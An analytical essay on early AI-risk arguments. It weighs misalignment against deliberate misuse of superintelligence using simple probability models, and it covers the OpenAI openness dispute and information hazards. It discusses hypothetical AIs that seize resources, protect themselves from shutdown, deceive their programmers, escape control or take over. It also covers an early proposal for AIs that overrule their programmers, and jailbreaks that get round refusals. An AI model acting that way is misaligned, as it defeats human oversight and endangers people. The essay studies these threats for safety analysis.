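An odd goal alone does not make a machine dangerous. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) used the example of a chess-playing robot to explain how such a machine could become dangerous. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented the paper at a conference just after Ron Arkin discussed the ethics of military robots. Omohundro responded to the suggestion that some listeners might be wishing for chess machines instead by saying that even chess robots could do harm (*AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, Self-Aware Systems, 2009).

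Suppose the robot always takes the action that it expects will win the most games of chess. It needs computing power to work out its moves, and money would buy it chess books and lessons from human tutors. It therefore develops subgoals of getting more of both, as Omohundro explains in a later text on his website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013). It can also protect itself against damage by spreading copies of itself over a wide area. Bostrom later generalized these incentives in his thesis of instrumental convergence.

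Real chess programs don't behave this way, because they only search through positions on a board and don't represent money, tutors or an off switch. This doesn't contradict Omohundro, who was writing about systems that learn and plan in the wider world, and who claimed only that they would be dangerous without very careful design. But it does limit his argument, because a machine has these incentives only if it can work out that things outside its immediate task affect its success, and can act on that.

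Yudkowsky and colleagues applied this reasoning to human survival in a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice". They argued that an AI may have other uses for the scarce resources people need. A superintelligence with robots and access to data networks could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy served its goals better than keeping people alive, people would be unlikely to survive. They dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction, in which machines come to resent their low status as a primate might. Yudkowsky had written earlier that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it has other uses for your atoms.

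One answer is that such a machine might leave people alone. Among the comments on a 2016 blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, a reader quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who pointed out that humans are much cleverer than ants and have not exterminated them, apart from the few that invade their homes. The same reader thought that a superintelligence might find space a better place to work. There is certainly more energy there. The share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth is

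$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6{,}400\ \text{km}}{150{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}}\right)^2 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-10}$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ is its distance from the Sun. A machine able to collect the rest could leave the Earth its sunlight and lose less than a billionth of the total. Bostrom makes a related point when he suggests that if a superintelligence has vast benefits to hand out, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life.

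A machine that cared about people only slightly might well spare them. The argument for extinction depends on a machine that gives people no weight or has some reason to remove them. It might have such a reason because it would start out on Earth, where the nearest resources are the ones people use. Mark Bahner, another reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that ants are useful to humans, whereas humans might be useless to a superintelligence and would probably be the only threat to it on Earth. A machine that expects people to switch it off or build a rival is no longer quite indifferent to them, though it still does not hate them.

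All of this assumes that the machine wins. Yudkowsky accepted that a hostile AI only as clever as a human genius would not be much more of a threat than a hostile human genius. But he thought AI was unlikely to progress all the way from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at Einstein. He argued that physics allows a brain that runs a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He suggested that such a mind might obtain nanotechnology within about a week by ordering proteins from existing laboratories, but said that this was only a method he had thought of himself. The speed is possible in principle, but we can't infer from that whether anyone will build such a machine, or how suddenly.

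### People look for a villain

Yudkowsky thought people found indifference hard to take seriously because they imagine every mind as human. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their participants firmly believed that God can be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about him, they tended to put him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They also gave it human limitations, though to a lesser extent. Someone who imagines an AI this way will probably ask what could make a person want to kill everybody, and the natural answer is hatred.

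Another explanation is that people underrate harm that nobody intends. In *The Bad Guy Bias* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson quotes the journalist Shankar Vedantam on experiments suggesting that a tragedy seems worse to us when a person caused it. Vedantam compares nations to television detectives, who spend nearly all their time on murder victims and very little on people who die in car accidents or from smoking. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, whom Vedantam interviewed, adds that people judge harmful actions much more harshly than harmful omissions. Hanson expects this bias to make people worry more about "evil alien intent" than about unintentional catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed in a comment below the post, writing that people kept asking him about Islamic terrorists building an AI instead of trying to understand how well-intentioned projects go wrong by default.

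The post supports the indifference side only slightly. It gives a reason to expect that people new to the subject will overrate malice, but no way to estimate how much. Vedantam can compare murders with road deaths only by counting the dead, and nobody can do that for superintelligence. Malice may also be a large danger even if people give it too much attention. A careless AI project doesn't fit the bias well either, since many people would have helped cause the disaster and could be blamed for it.

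### Controlling the builders and controlling the machine

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a wide audience, Bostrom divided the difficulty into two agency problems. Economists use this term when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may have different aims, as when a house owner hires a builder.

The first of Bostrom's problems is between people. The sponsor of an AI project, perhaps a government or a group of investors, has to make sure that the developers build what the sponsor wants. A programmer might secretly add a goal of his own. Organisations have faced such problems for centuries, so they vet staff, divide up responsibilities and bring in auditors. The second problem is between the project and the system it builds. Bostrom considered it new and thought it would need new methods. An auditor can usually follow what an accountant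 has done, but may be unable to follow what a far cleverer machine has done.

Hanson had drawn a similar distinction in a 2008 post, *Friendly Projects vs. Products*. He separated project friendliness, whether the winners of a race to build AI would treat the losers decently, from product friendliness, whether the AIs would cooperate with their creators or rebel. When he wondered which was the main concern about Friendly AI, Yudkowsky chose product friendliness "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

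Hanson thought the second problem was less serious. People who run a project have strong incentives not to build something that turns on them, he wrote, so the main cause of failure would be poor judgement by overconfident leaders. If every project understood the danger, each would isolate its creatures, test their values and slow down enough to keep track of them. Yudkowsky replied that caution would not be enough. He argued that the builders need a system that can modify itself a billion times without altering its ultimate values, and that those values have to be exactly right. This would take mathematics that nobody had, and without it, he wrote, "all good guys are helpless". He conceded that the problem had other parts, but thought the mathematics was the only impossible one.

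Hanson reasonably asked why tests on creatures of nearly human ability would reveal nothing useful about their later values. The tank story does not fully answer him. It shows that a test can mislead when conditions change, but not that all tests will, or that builders who expect conditions to change cannot design better ones.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about the mathematics, he had only shown which problem was harder, and the harder problem is not necessarily the more dangerous one. People have tried to restrain the powerful for thousands of years and still often fail. Bostrom's first agency problem, in which a sponsor cannot trust his developers, does not cover this failure either. If the sponsor himself means harm, solving that problem helps him by making his developers loyal.

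### An AI with a conscience

Bostrom's scheme includes sponsors, developers and a machine, but no customers. Much of the early writing also leaves customers out, partly because of the kind of machine its authors hoped to build. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that was, and that a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong.

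Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fought over which side of the road to drive on. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would take orders from neither, but would find out which side led to fewer accidents and direct the cars there. Under the Sysop, the guardian he thought a Friendly AI might become, people who disliked interference could do as they pleased with any physical matter they controlled. If one of them tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, the attempt would fail with an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, and meant it only to show that an all-powerful guardian need not be intrusive. His aside about an AI that objects to a task and sends the customer away to buy a mere tool reflects the same expectation.

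Nobody can misuse a Friendly machine in the ordinary sense. If a machine helps a poisoner, its makers have failed to make it Friendly, and the murder counts as a failure of control. Misuse therefore ranks second almost by definition. The makers choose the machine's values and everybody else lives with the results, but this account has hardly any users, meaning people who give the machine orders and expect it to obey.

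Yudkowsky had another reason to leave users out. He expected a first-mover effect, in which the fate of humanity depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. If so, a careful team would have to succeed only once. What customers do with the hundredth AI system would hardly matter, because the first one would already have settled how everyone lives.

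If there was no sudden jump, his fallback was for researchers to try to make most AIs Friendly, perhaps under laws that required them to publish their methods. The Friendly majority would then keep the others in check, much as society copes with criminals. He also considered a situation with no remedy, in which a single bad AI could destroy humanity despite all the good ones and nobody could stop people from building more AIs, so a bad one would eventually appear. A single malicious builder would matter most in this situation, which he thought unlikely.

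The assumption about users was the weaker part of the argument. A machine that can refuse orders will do so only if its builders want it to, and they may prefer obedience. Bostrom had allowed for a superintelligence whose only goal was to serve one particular person. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to make it do what customers ask. If the company succeeds, it will have solved much of the technical control problem, but its customers will be free to use the AI to do harm.

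Yudkowsky also thought that the tendency to abuse power evolved in humans and that minds in general need not have it. If he was right, a well-made AI might deserve more trust than any human ruler. But humans, who in his view do have this tendency, would decide what sort of AI to make.

### What if someone builds a hostile AI on purpose?

In March 2016, Caplan replied to four statements on which Yudkowsky had asked for his view. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and that a paperclip maker would have reason to seize resources and deceive its programmers. But he rejected the idea that AIs might plausibly gain ability very fast or become vastly more capable than people. He thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky on that point, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. He therefore also rejected the fourth statement, that unfriendly AI is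 a critical problem.

Caplan thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He found it plausible that AIs might be dangerously un-nice, "though only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose", but this possibility frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He even thought AI might make nuclear politics a little safer, because human error and passion had contributed so much to its dangers.

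Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which of three views Caplan held. The first was that a paperclip maker would be harmless even if it were smarter than people. The second was that one of roughly human intelligence would be harmless, and that none would ever get much smarter. The third was that such machines were improbable unless governments made them that way deliberately. Caplan's post suggests that he held both of the last two views. Yudkowsky also made a prediction about an AI that could match people in every ability that a one-hour conversation can test, which is a much stricter standard than sounding human in a chat. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as usual two years after such an AI appeared.

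A commenter called John made the most direct objection, pointing out that Caplan had accepted that machines with all sorts of goals would grab resources and hide their intentions. This seems to imply that dangerous AIs are easy to make by accident, in which case a malevolent government would be unnecessary. Another reader, a programmer, had repaired bugs that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware. Those repairs had always required restarting the machine and restoring from a backup, and the world has no backup to restore from.

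Caplan could answer John. A machine of modest ability that wants to seize resources will fail, and its owners will switch it off, while one that a hostile government builds has an army behind it. What divides them is how often well-meaning projects end in disaster. Suppose that a share $m$ of the projects able to build very powerful AI are malicious and that all of these end in catastrophe. Suppose also that a well-meaning project ends in catastrophe with probability $f$. Then the share of catastrophes that come from malice is

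$$\frac{m}{m + (1-m)f}$$

Suppose a share $m$ of AI projects is malicious and a share $f$ of the well-meaning ones fail. If $m$ is 2% and $f$ is 50%, malice accounts for about 4% of catastrophes. If $f$ is only 1%, malice accounts for about 67%. Yudkowsky's remark that few people would destroy the world on purpose means that $m$ is small, but indifference is the more likely cause only if $f$ is larger than $m$. Every advance in making AI safe lowers $f$, and Caplan seems to have thought it was already close to zero. He also expected deliberate misuse to be about as bad as existing tyrannies, so he thought both dangers were smaller than Yudkowsky did.

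Some who shared Yudkowsky's alarm about superintelligence still thought the field had neglected malice. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a taxonomy of the ways AI could become dangerous. He listed deliberate construction separately from designers' mistakes, influences from the environment and changes a system makes to itself. In 2016 he and Federico Pistono discussed how someone might create a malevolent AI. They noted that computer security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and complained that work on AI safety had produced many proposals for safe machines but nothing comparable on hostile ones.

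Early writers on AI risk were right that an AI accident could happen without anyone intending harm, but some people may still intend it. A government that wants a superintelligence to conquer its neighbours has the same problem as a well-meaning team, because few of the goals it could give the system would produce the result it wants. It may end up with a system that makes paperclips instead. Someone who wants everyone dead has an easier job, because almost any goal would achieve that if the argument from indifference is correct.

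## Would someone misusing a superintelligence have to control it first?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) predicted that if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI, it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He expected an AI trained by researchers to make people smile to cover it with tiny smiley faces. "The outcome is exactly the same," he wrote, and he thought university and company researchers would probably cause it long before terrorists could. He said he would worry about terrorists after he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-meaning young researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital.

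The outcome would be the same because it is difficult to steer an AI, which means getting it to pursue the aim its builder has chosen, whether that aim is good or bad. A terrorist who wants a worldwide caliphate has to give the machine that aim, and he faces the same problem as a researcher who wants people to be happy. If neither can do it, the argument from indifference applies to both machines. Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, a designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome".

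His claim that researchers would build a superintelligence before terrorists did is about money and talent. It would matter even if terrorists could control one perfectly, because he expected the first superintelligence to determine how everyone lives. The claim is hard to dispute for al-Qaeda. But a government can hire the same brilliant researchers and give them more money than any venture capitalist could, and he does not discuss governments in this passage.

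He also did not assume that people who could steer a superintelligence would use it well. He compared AI projects with revolutions. Many would-be revolutionaries never get beyond planning the new order in cafés. He thought most revolutions that succeed go on to wreak havoc, because their leaders fail at the last part of the job, which is being nice. This failure is rare only because few revolutions get that far. The comparison supports working on steering first, but it also implies that once builders learn to steer a superintelligence, most of them may do something terrible with it.

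Yudkowsky then imagined terrorists skilled enough to solve the technical problems, and argued that even then humanity would not automatically be doomed. Terrorists careful enough to do that would worry about their own mistakes. They might ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, and see that they should follow it themselves. That programmer would never agree to implement the Qur'an, so the advice would have to be acceptable to both sides. Yudkowsky thought it would resemble his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree.

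This is the least convincing part of the passage, because an engineer can check a missile many times without ever doubting the war. When Yudkowsky asks whether careful projects would have anything left to fight over, he also excludes the hardest case, projects run by "Dennises", his name for people who just want to take over the world. People worried about misuse have in mind exactly this kind of person, working with good engineers.

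### How good would steering have to be?

A small model shows when misuse would overtake misalignment. Suppose that somebody builds one superintelligence, and let

- $s$ be the chance that its builders can steer it;
- $m$ be the share of possible builders who want a catastrophe;
- $c$ be the chance that a system nobody can steer causes one.

A catastrophe through misuse requires builders who want one and can steer, so its probability is $ms$. A catastrophe through misalignment requires a system that its builders cannot steer, whatever they wanted, so its probability is $c(1-s)$. Misuse is the larger risk when

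$$ms > c(1-s), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If 5% of builders want a catastrophe and an unsteered system causes one 90% of the time, misuse is the greater risk only if the chance that builders can steer the system exceeds about 95%. If an unsteered system causes a catastrophe only 10% of the time, the threshold falls to about 67%.

| Chance that builders can steer | Risk from misuse | Risk from misalignment if $c$ = 90% | Risk from misalignment if $c$ = 10% |
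|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 45% | 5% |
| 67% | 3.3% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The 5% figure is invented, and it includes would-be tyrants only if permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe. Someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe should use a much smaller figure, which moves both thresholds closer to 100%.

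Yudkowsky thought that $c$ was close to 1 and that nobody yet knew how to steer a superintelligence, so he hardly worried about misuse. Caplan doubted that machines would do much damage unless a government wanted them to. He would have put $c$ so low that misuse was the larger worry even if people could steer the machines only poorly.

The two risks add up to $c-(c-m)s$, so better steering lowers the total whenever $c$ is larger than $m$, even though it makes misuse more likely. With $c$ at 90%, going from no steering to perfect steering cuts the total from 90% to 5%, all of it from misuse. Someone can therefore consistently hold that steering deserves the work now and that misuse will be the main danger once that work succeeds.

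The model has one system and one set of builders, so it leaves out customers, thieves and rivals. It treats steering as all or nothing, although a system might obey its owner on small tasks and not on large ones. It counts a tyranny with billions of survivors as equal to extinction. It also assumes that malicious and well-meaning builders steer equally well, and that $m$ stays the same as steering improves. But more people may want a superintelligence for conquest once they know it would obey them, in which case $m$ would rise with $s$.

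### The quarrel over OpenAI

In December 2015 several well-known people in Silicon Valley announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that aimed to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted the interview and attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

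Musk told Levy that many AIs would probably be better than a few, and that it would also be good for them to be extensions of individual people's will. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but he said everyone would be able to use it, not just a company such as Google. Levy asked whether this would help Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that together they keep the bad ones in check. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, whereas nothing could counteract a single all-powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk also said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

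Alexander complained that both sides of the interview discussed using a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". If Dr. Evil managed to use one, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because nobody had any right to expect that the first superintelligence would be controllable. He proposed a different villain, Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first and does not think about safety. His rival, Dr. Good, tests his AI for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, since skipping the tests saves years. If Dr. Good publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing. Yudkowsky had feared careless researchers more than terrorists, and Alexander applied the same reasoning to what a laboratory should publish.

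Whether openness raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous an unsteered system is. Suppose, using invented figures, that builders have a 50% chance of steering the system if they work in secret, but only 40% if they work openly, because openness makes them hurry. Suppose also that secrecy carries a 2.5% risk of catastrophic misuse and, very generously to OpenAI, that openness removes it entirely. If an unsteered system causes a catastrophe 90% of the time, openness raises the total risk from 47.5% to 54%. If it does so 10% of the time, openness lowers the total from 7.5% to 6%.

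On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that who controls AI matters if it improves slowly and people can adjust each version until it cooperates. He thought OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. A malicious owner, whom he called Dr. Evil, would also be a real danger if an AI could quickly outgrow the American military and still do as its owner wished, but then nobody should give him the research. Alexander's main fear was a "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from being as clever as a cow in January to far beyond human ability in February, before anyone has had time to learn how to control it.

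He argued that this could happen because something like it had happened before. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and then only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because people tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours, and later generations got from spears to nuclear weapons mostly by accumulating knowledge.

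*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a direct reply to Alexander, likewise argues that an AI's need to gain knowledge by interacting with the world limits how fast it can improve. The reply also predicts that the first AI of human ability will need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and will already use them fairly efficiently, which leaves little room for a sudden jump. It concedes that openness might help a secret project run by Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral, but expects governments to detect such a project and stop it. That would work against a private project, but it gives no protection if the government itself is misusing the AI.

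Alexander also relied on governments. He expected them to break up or regulate any company that used AI to become too powerful, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. Even if Google secretly took over the world, he thought, the result would not be a disaster on the scale of human extinction. He asked whether Larry Page, Google's co-founder, would really be a worse ruler than existing ones. He has moved from claiming that misuse requires control to claiming that misuse would be less bad. His choice of a mild tyrant makes the second claim easier to defend, since a cruel one with a superintelligence might rule for ever.

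Bostrom examined the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, whose main findings are quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016). He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten the race just as advanced AI arrives, leaving developers unable to take precautions and still win. He also saw a benefit in a tighter race, because it makes any single developer less likely to become powerful enough to keep everything for itself.

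People who worked on AI safety did not all share Alexander's priorities. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the field and thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to build such a machine and choose its values. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later criticism, argues that a credible new rival gives DeepMind, then a leading laboratory, more reason to hurry, and that published results help other competitors who may care less about safety. Both points apply even if OpenAI itself is careful.

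At least one of OpenAI's founders privately accepted much of this. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, but that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in March 2024.

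### What if the system is less than superintelligent?

People can do great harm with a system that could never take over the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the example of specialised AI that can predict new and highly toxic chemicals. A poisoner needs only a list of molecules from it. If nobody can steer such a program, it produces useless molecules, so $c$ is tiny in the model. If $c$ is 1% and $m$ is still 5%, misuse is the larger risk once the chance of steering passes 17%.

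The early writers could accept this, since their ranking was about superintelligence and outcomes as bad as extinction. They could add that an AI able to help one person kill everybody would have to be so capable that its own goals would matter too. Misuse and misalignment would then start to threaten human survival at about the same time.

That answer assumes that an AI's abilities rise together. An AI might become very good at designing viruses while it is still very bad at making plans, deceiving its owners or defending itself. For years, a malicious person might then be able to use it to cause a global catastrophe even though it posed no threat of its own. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that, besides a design, making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill and equipment that most of the people who might benefit from a chatbot's help cannot get. An AI that could replace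 the skilled staff would have many of the abilities that make misalignment dangerous.

The order of events also matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misuse of weaker systems ends civilisation before anyone builds a superintelligence, and a 30% chance that a superintelligence, once built, causes a catastrophe through misalignment. The overall risk from misalignment is then 27%, because in a tenth of cases nobody survives to build one. Misalignment is still the larger danger with these figures, but the danger from misuse comes first. A smaller disaster caused by misuse could also make misalignment more likely, for instance if an attack started a war and governments rushed to build a superintelligence before they knew how to control it.

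### Does a destroyer need to steer?

Destroying something usually takes less skill than making it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky calls wiping out humanity an "easier problem" than building Friendly AI. The ways he lists to cause extinction include tinkering with designs until one starts to improve itself, letting programs evolve, and waiting for computers fast enough to make up for the builder's ignorance.

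A malicious builder may therefore need much less precision than a well-meaning one. In the extreme case, malicious builders always cause the catastrophe they want, and only well-meaning builders have to steer. The risk from misuse is then $m$ and the risk from misalignment is $(1-m)\,c\,(1-s)$. With $m$ at 5%, the threshold falls from 95% to 94% if $c$ is 90%, and from 67% to 47% if $c$ is 10%. So the objection makes little difference if an unsteered superintelligence would nearly always be fatal, because malicious people are still only 5% of the builders. It matters much more if an unsteered system would usually be harmless.

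How much control a malicious builder needs depends on what he wants. A conqueror needs a machine that defeats his enemies, spares his own side and keeps obeying him after he has won, so he has to solve something close to the full control problem. The argument that misuse requires control fails for someone who wants everybody dead, because he can succeed without controlling the machine. If $c$ is 90%, he has a 90% chance of success.

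Some people want to end the world. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence, discusses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated people in their twenties and thirties, some with scientific training. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. They developed chemical and biological weapons and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. The cult's attacks killed dozens of people, but Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million.

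But Aum's members expected to survive as an elect. A machine that turned everyone into paperclips would have killed them too, so even they would have needed to control it. Nielsen notes that other groups have intended to die along with everyone else. Only these groups could carry out their plans without controlling the superintelligence. They are presumably a tiny share of the people able to build one, and Nielsen adds that apocalyptic groups are often not very competent.

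These groups will need less competence as computing gets cheaper. The only part of Yudkowsky's answer that applies to them is his claim that better-funded researchers will build a superintelligence first. That is reassuring only if those researchers build a safe one, and either it or some government can then stop everyone else from trying.

### Does better control arm the wrong people?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that success with alignment may make misuse more dangerous, and they ask whether this is unavoidable. An AI aligned with one group has no reason to respect the interests of anyone outside that group. If the group includes everyone whose interests count morally, then in theory alignment does not increase the risk of misuse. Coherent extrapolated volition, which draws on the wishes of all humanity, was an attempt at something like this.

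The difficulty in practice is that people can use the same techniques to replace a generous aim with a selfish one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider several:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and its developers train it to produce more of the kind that people prefer.
- In constitutional AI, another AI makes the comparisons.
- In representation engineering, developers alter the activity inside the model directly, for example to make it more honest. They can also make it less honest in the same way.

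The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it easier to "train pernicious systems". Companies use these techniques to make their models refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. Anybody can try clever wording on a public chatbot. Altering a model's internal activity requires much fuller access, which for now is mostly limited to the model's designers, people who steal it, and people who download a model that a company has released. Designers are the greater worry if they work for a dictator.

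Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a superintelligence with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be so much cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. But its builders may prefer an obedient one. Many safety researchers, for instance, want an AI to be corrigible, which means that people can correct its goals, because otherwise nobody could fix a mistaken one. Corrigibility also lets a thief or a tyrant change the AI's goals.

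Partial success at controlling a superintelligence might be the worst outcome, because the system could obey well enough to carry out one terrible order and still be likely to escape control later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise this possibility. The threshold model cannot represent it, because in that model a system is either under control or not. If current control techniques work on today's systems but would fail on a superintelligence, they help people misuse AI now without doing much to prevent a takeover later.

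Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. Alignment may still remove more risk than it adds, so they do not conclude that researchers should give up on it. In the model, alignment reduces total risk as long as $c$ is larger than $m$.

Nielsen goes further, arguing that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives, and that it does not fundamentally matter whether people or machines wield it. In his view, work on alignment makes that power arrive sooner. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products ever. Its success attracted enormous sums of money and helped start a race. He argues that companies will pay for this sort of safety anyway because it makes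 their products sell, while nobody pays enough for defences against the dangerous technologies that AI may help people discover. Some readers took him to be saying that misuse was the real problem. He answered that this was literally true in a sense but missed his point, because how people deal with one danger strongly affects the other.

His argument bears on the model's assumption of a single builder. If a technique for steering spreads, many people will hold steerable systems, and what matters is the chance that at least one of them wants a catastrophe. For $n$ independent holders this is

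$$1-(1-m)^n$$

With $m$ at 5%, the chance that at least one holder would misuse a superintelligence passes 50% at fourteen holders. Altman's answer in 2015 was that the other holders would stop the bad one. That may work when defending is about as easy as attacking, but Nielsen doubts that it always is and gives fire as an example. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet by one estimate fire cost the United States about $328 billion in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion in losses. Fire also shows that people can live with a cheap means of destruction if they spend enough on defence, but they had thousands of years to work out how.

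The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence will dominate the world anyway, alignment is the right goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of making superintelligence safe, and a part that markets are likely to supply. Byrnes's objection is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2004, when he expected the first superintelligence to decide everything. If that is right, there will never be fourteen holders, and whoever builds the first superintelligence must be able to steer it. Nielsen's point about markets does not apply to 2004, when hardly anyone was paying for work on alignment. His market argument is stronger as advice on what an extra researcher should do in 2025 than as evidence that the early writers chose the wrong problem.

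Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest two measures that might reduce both dangers: slowing the race between companies and between states, and requiring outside assessment of powerful systems before release. They also favour research on robustness, which makes a system's behaviour more stable without making it easier to redirect. They expect laws and institutions to have more effect on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover. Misuse depends on who has access to an AI, what other resources they have and who is watching them. Governments can change all of these, but they may be unable to do anything about a sufficiently powerful machine with hostile goals once it has escaped human control.

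## Were there strategic reasons not to describe AI as a weapon?

A government that expects a superintelligence to defeat all its rivals has a reason to build one first. Someone who feared such a race might prefer to talk about machines that nobody can control, since few governments want a weapon that destroys its owner. There is little evidence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom played down misuse partly for this reason. Both published strategic thoughts about secrecy, governments and races, but neither said he put the control problem first to avoid drawing military attention to AI. Several of their colleagues discussed AI and military power in public.

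### Telling an enemy where to look

Bostrom certainly had the concepts that such a strategy would need. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He describes several kinds, including these:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
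- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Simply learning that a bomb is possible can help.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public.

Drawing attention to a threat can be dangerous because an attacker has countless ways to do harm and has to search for a good one. If defenders talk constantly about viruses, he learns that viruses are promising, and they help him most when they have correctly identified their own worst weakness.

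Suppose that in 2005 someone had told a defence ministry that the first superintelligence would bring decisive power. The message would mainly have drawn the ministry's attention to the possibility. It would have contained no useful data, because nobody knew how to build a superintelligence, and the idea was hardly new, because Good had published it in the 1960s. The attention could still matter a great deal, though hardly at all if officials had already considered the possibility.

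But a warning about loss of control also draws attention to AI's potential power. An uncontrollable machine is only a serious danger if it is powerful, so anyone who explains the danger has to say that the machine would be overwhelmingly powerful. A general can believe this and assume that his own engineers will keep the machine under control. Bostrom gives this kind of warning in the same paper, where he writes that AI might one day surpass biological intelligence and become "extremely powerful". He probably wouldn't have included this in a paper on dangerous knowledge if he had thought it vital to keep quiet about it.

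Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing rather than impose secrecy, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. Suppression can also backfire, as when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that then became a bestseller. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets use them to get ahead, and that openness makes a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime. But Bostrom leaves the policy question open, and admits that even research into existential risks might do more harm than good, because people who have a good idea are tempted to share it.

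### A machine not worth fighting over

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would be guided by what humanity would want if it were wiser. One stated purpose was to give people no motive to fight over the first superintelligence. Groups would have much less reason to fear a rival finishing first if every project were building a machine to serve everyone rather than its builder.

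The evidence for this motive is strong, because Yudkowsky stated it himself. But it is a reason to design the machine in a certain way, and it does not require anyone to hide how powerful the machine would be. The design works only if rivals believe that the machine will follow the wishes of all humanity, and a government would find it hard to check that a foreign laboratory had not used its own wishes instead. Some people would fight anyway because they dislike what humanity as a whole would choose.

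### What did Yudkowsky expect from governments?

In June 2011 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. An audience member asked whether a government might classify its AI research and so concentrate the technology in one place. In the transcript, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2011), *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky answered that when governments try to develop AI, nothing happens, though this might change over the next few decades. He thought progress depended on finding bright researchers and leaving them alone, and that extra staff and computers would not be enough. He was therefore "not very afraid of the government". Hanson thought a country in a total war would be wise to keep a technology with strong military uses to itself, but that in peacetime it would usually gain more by sharing.

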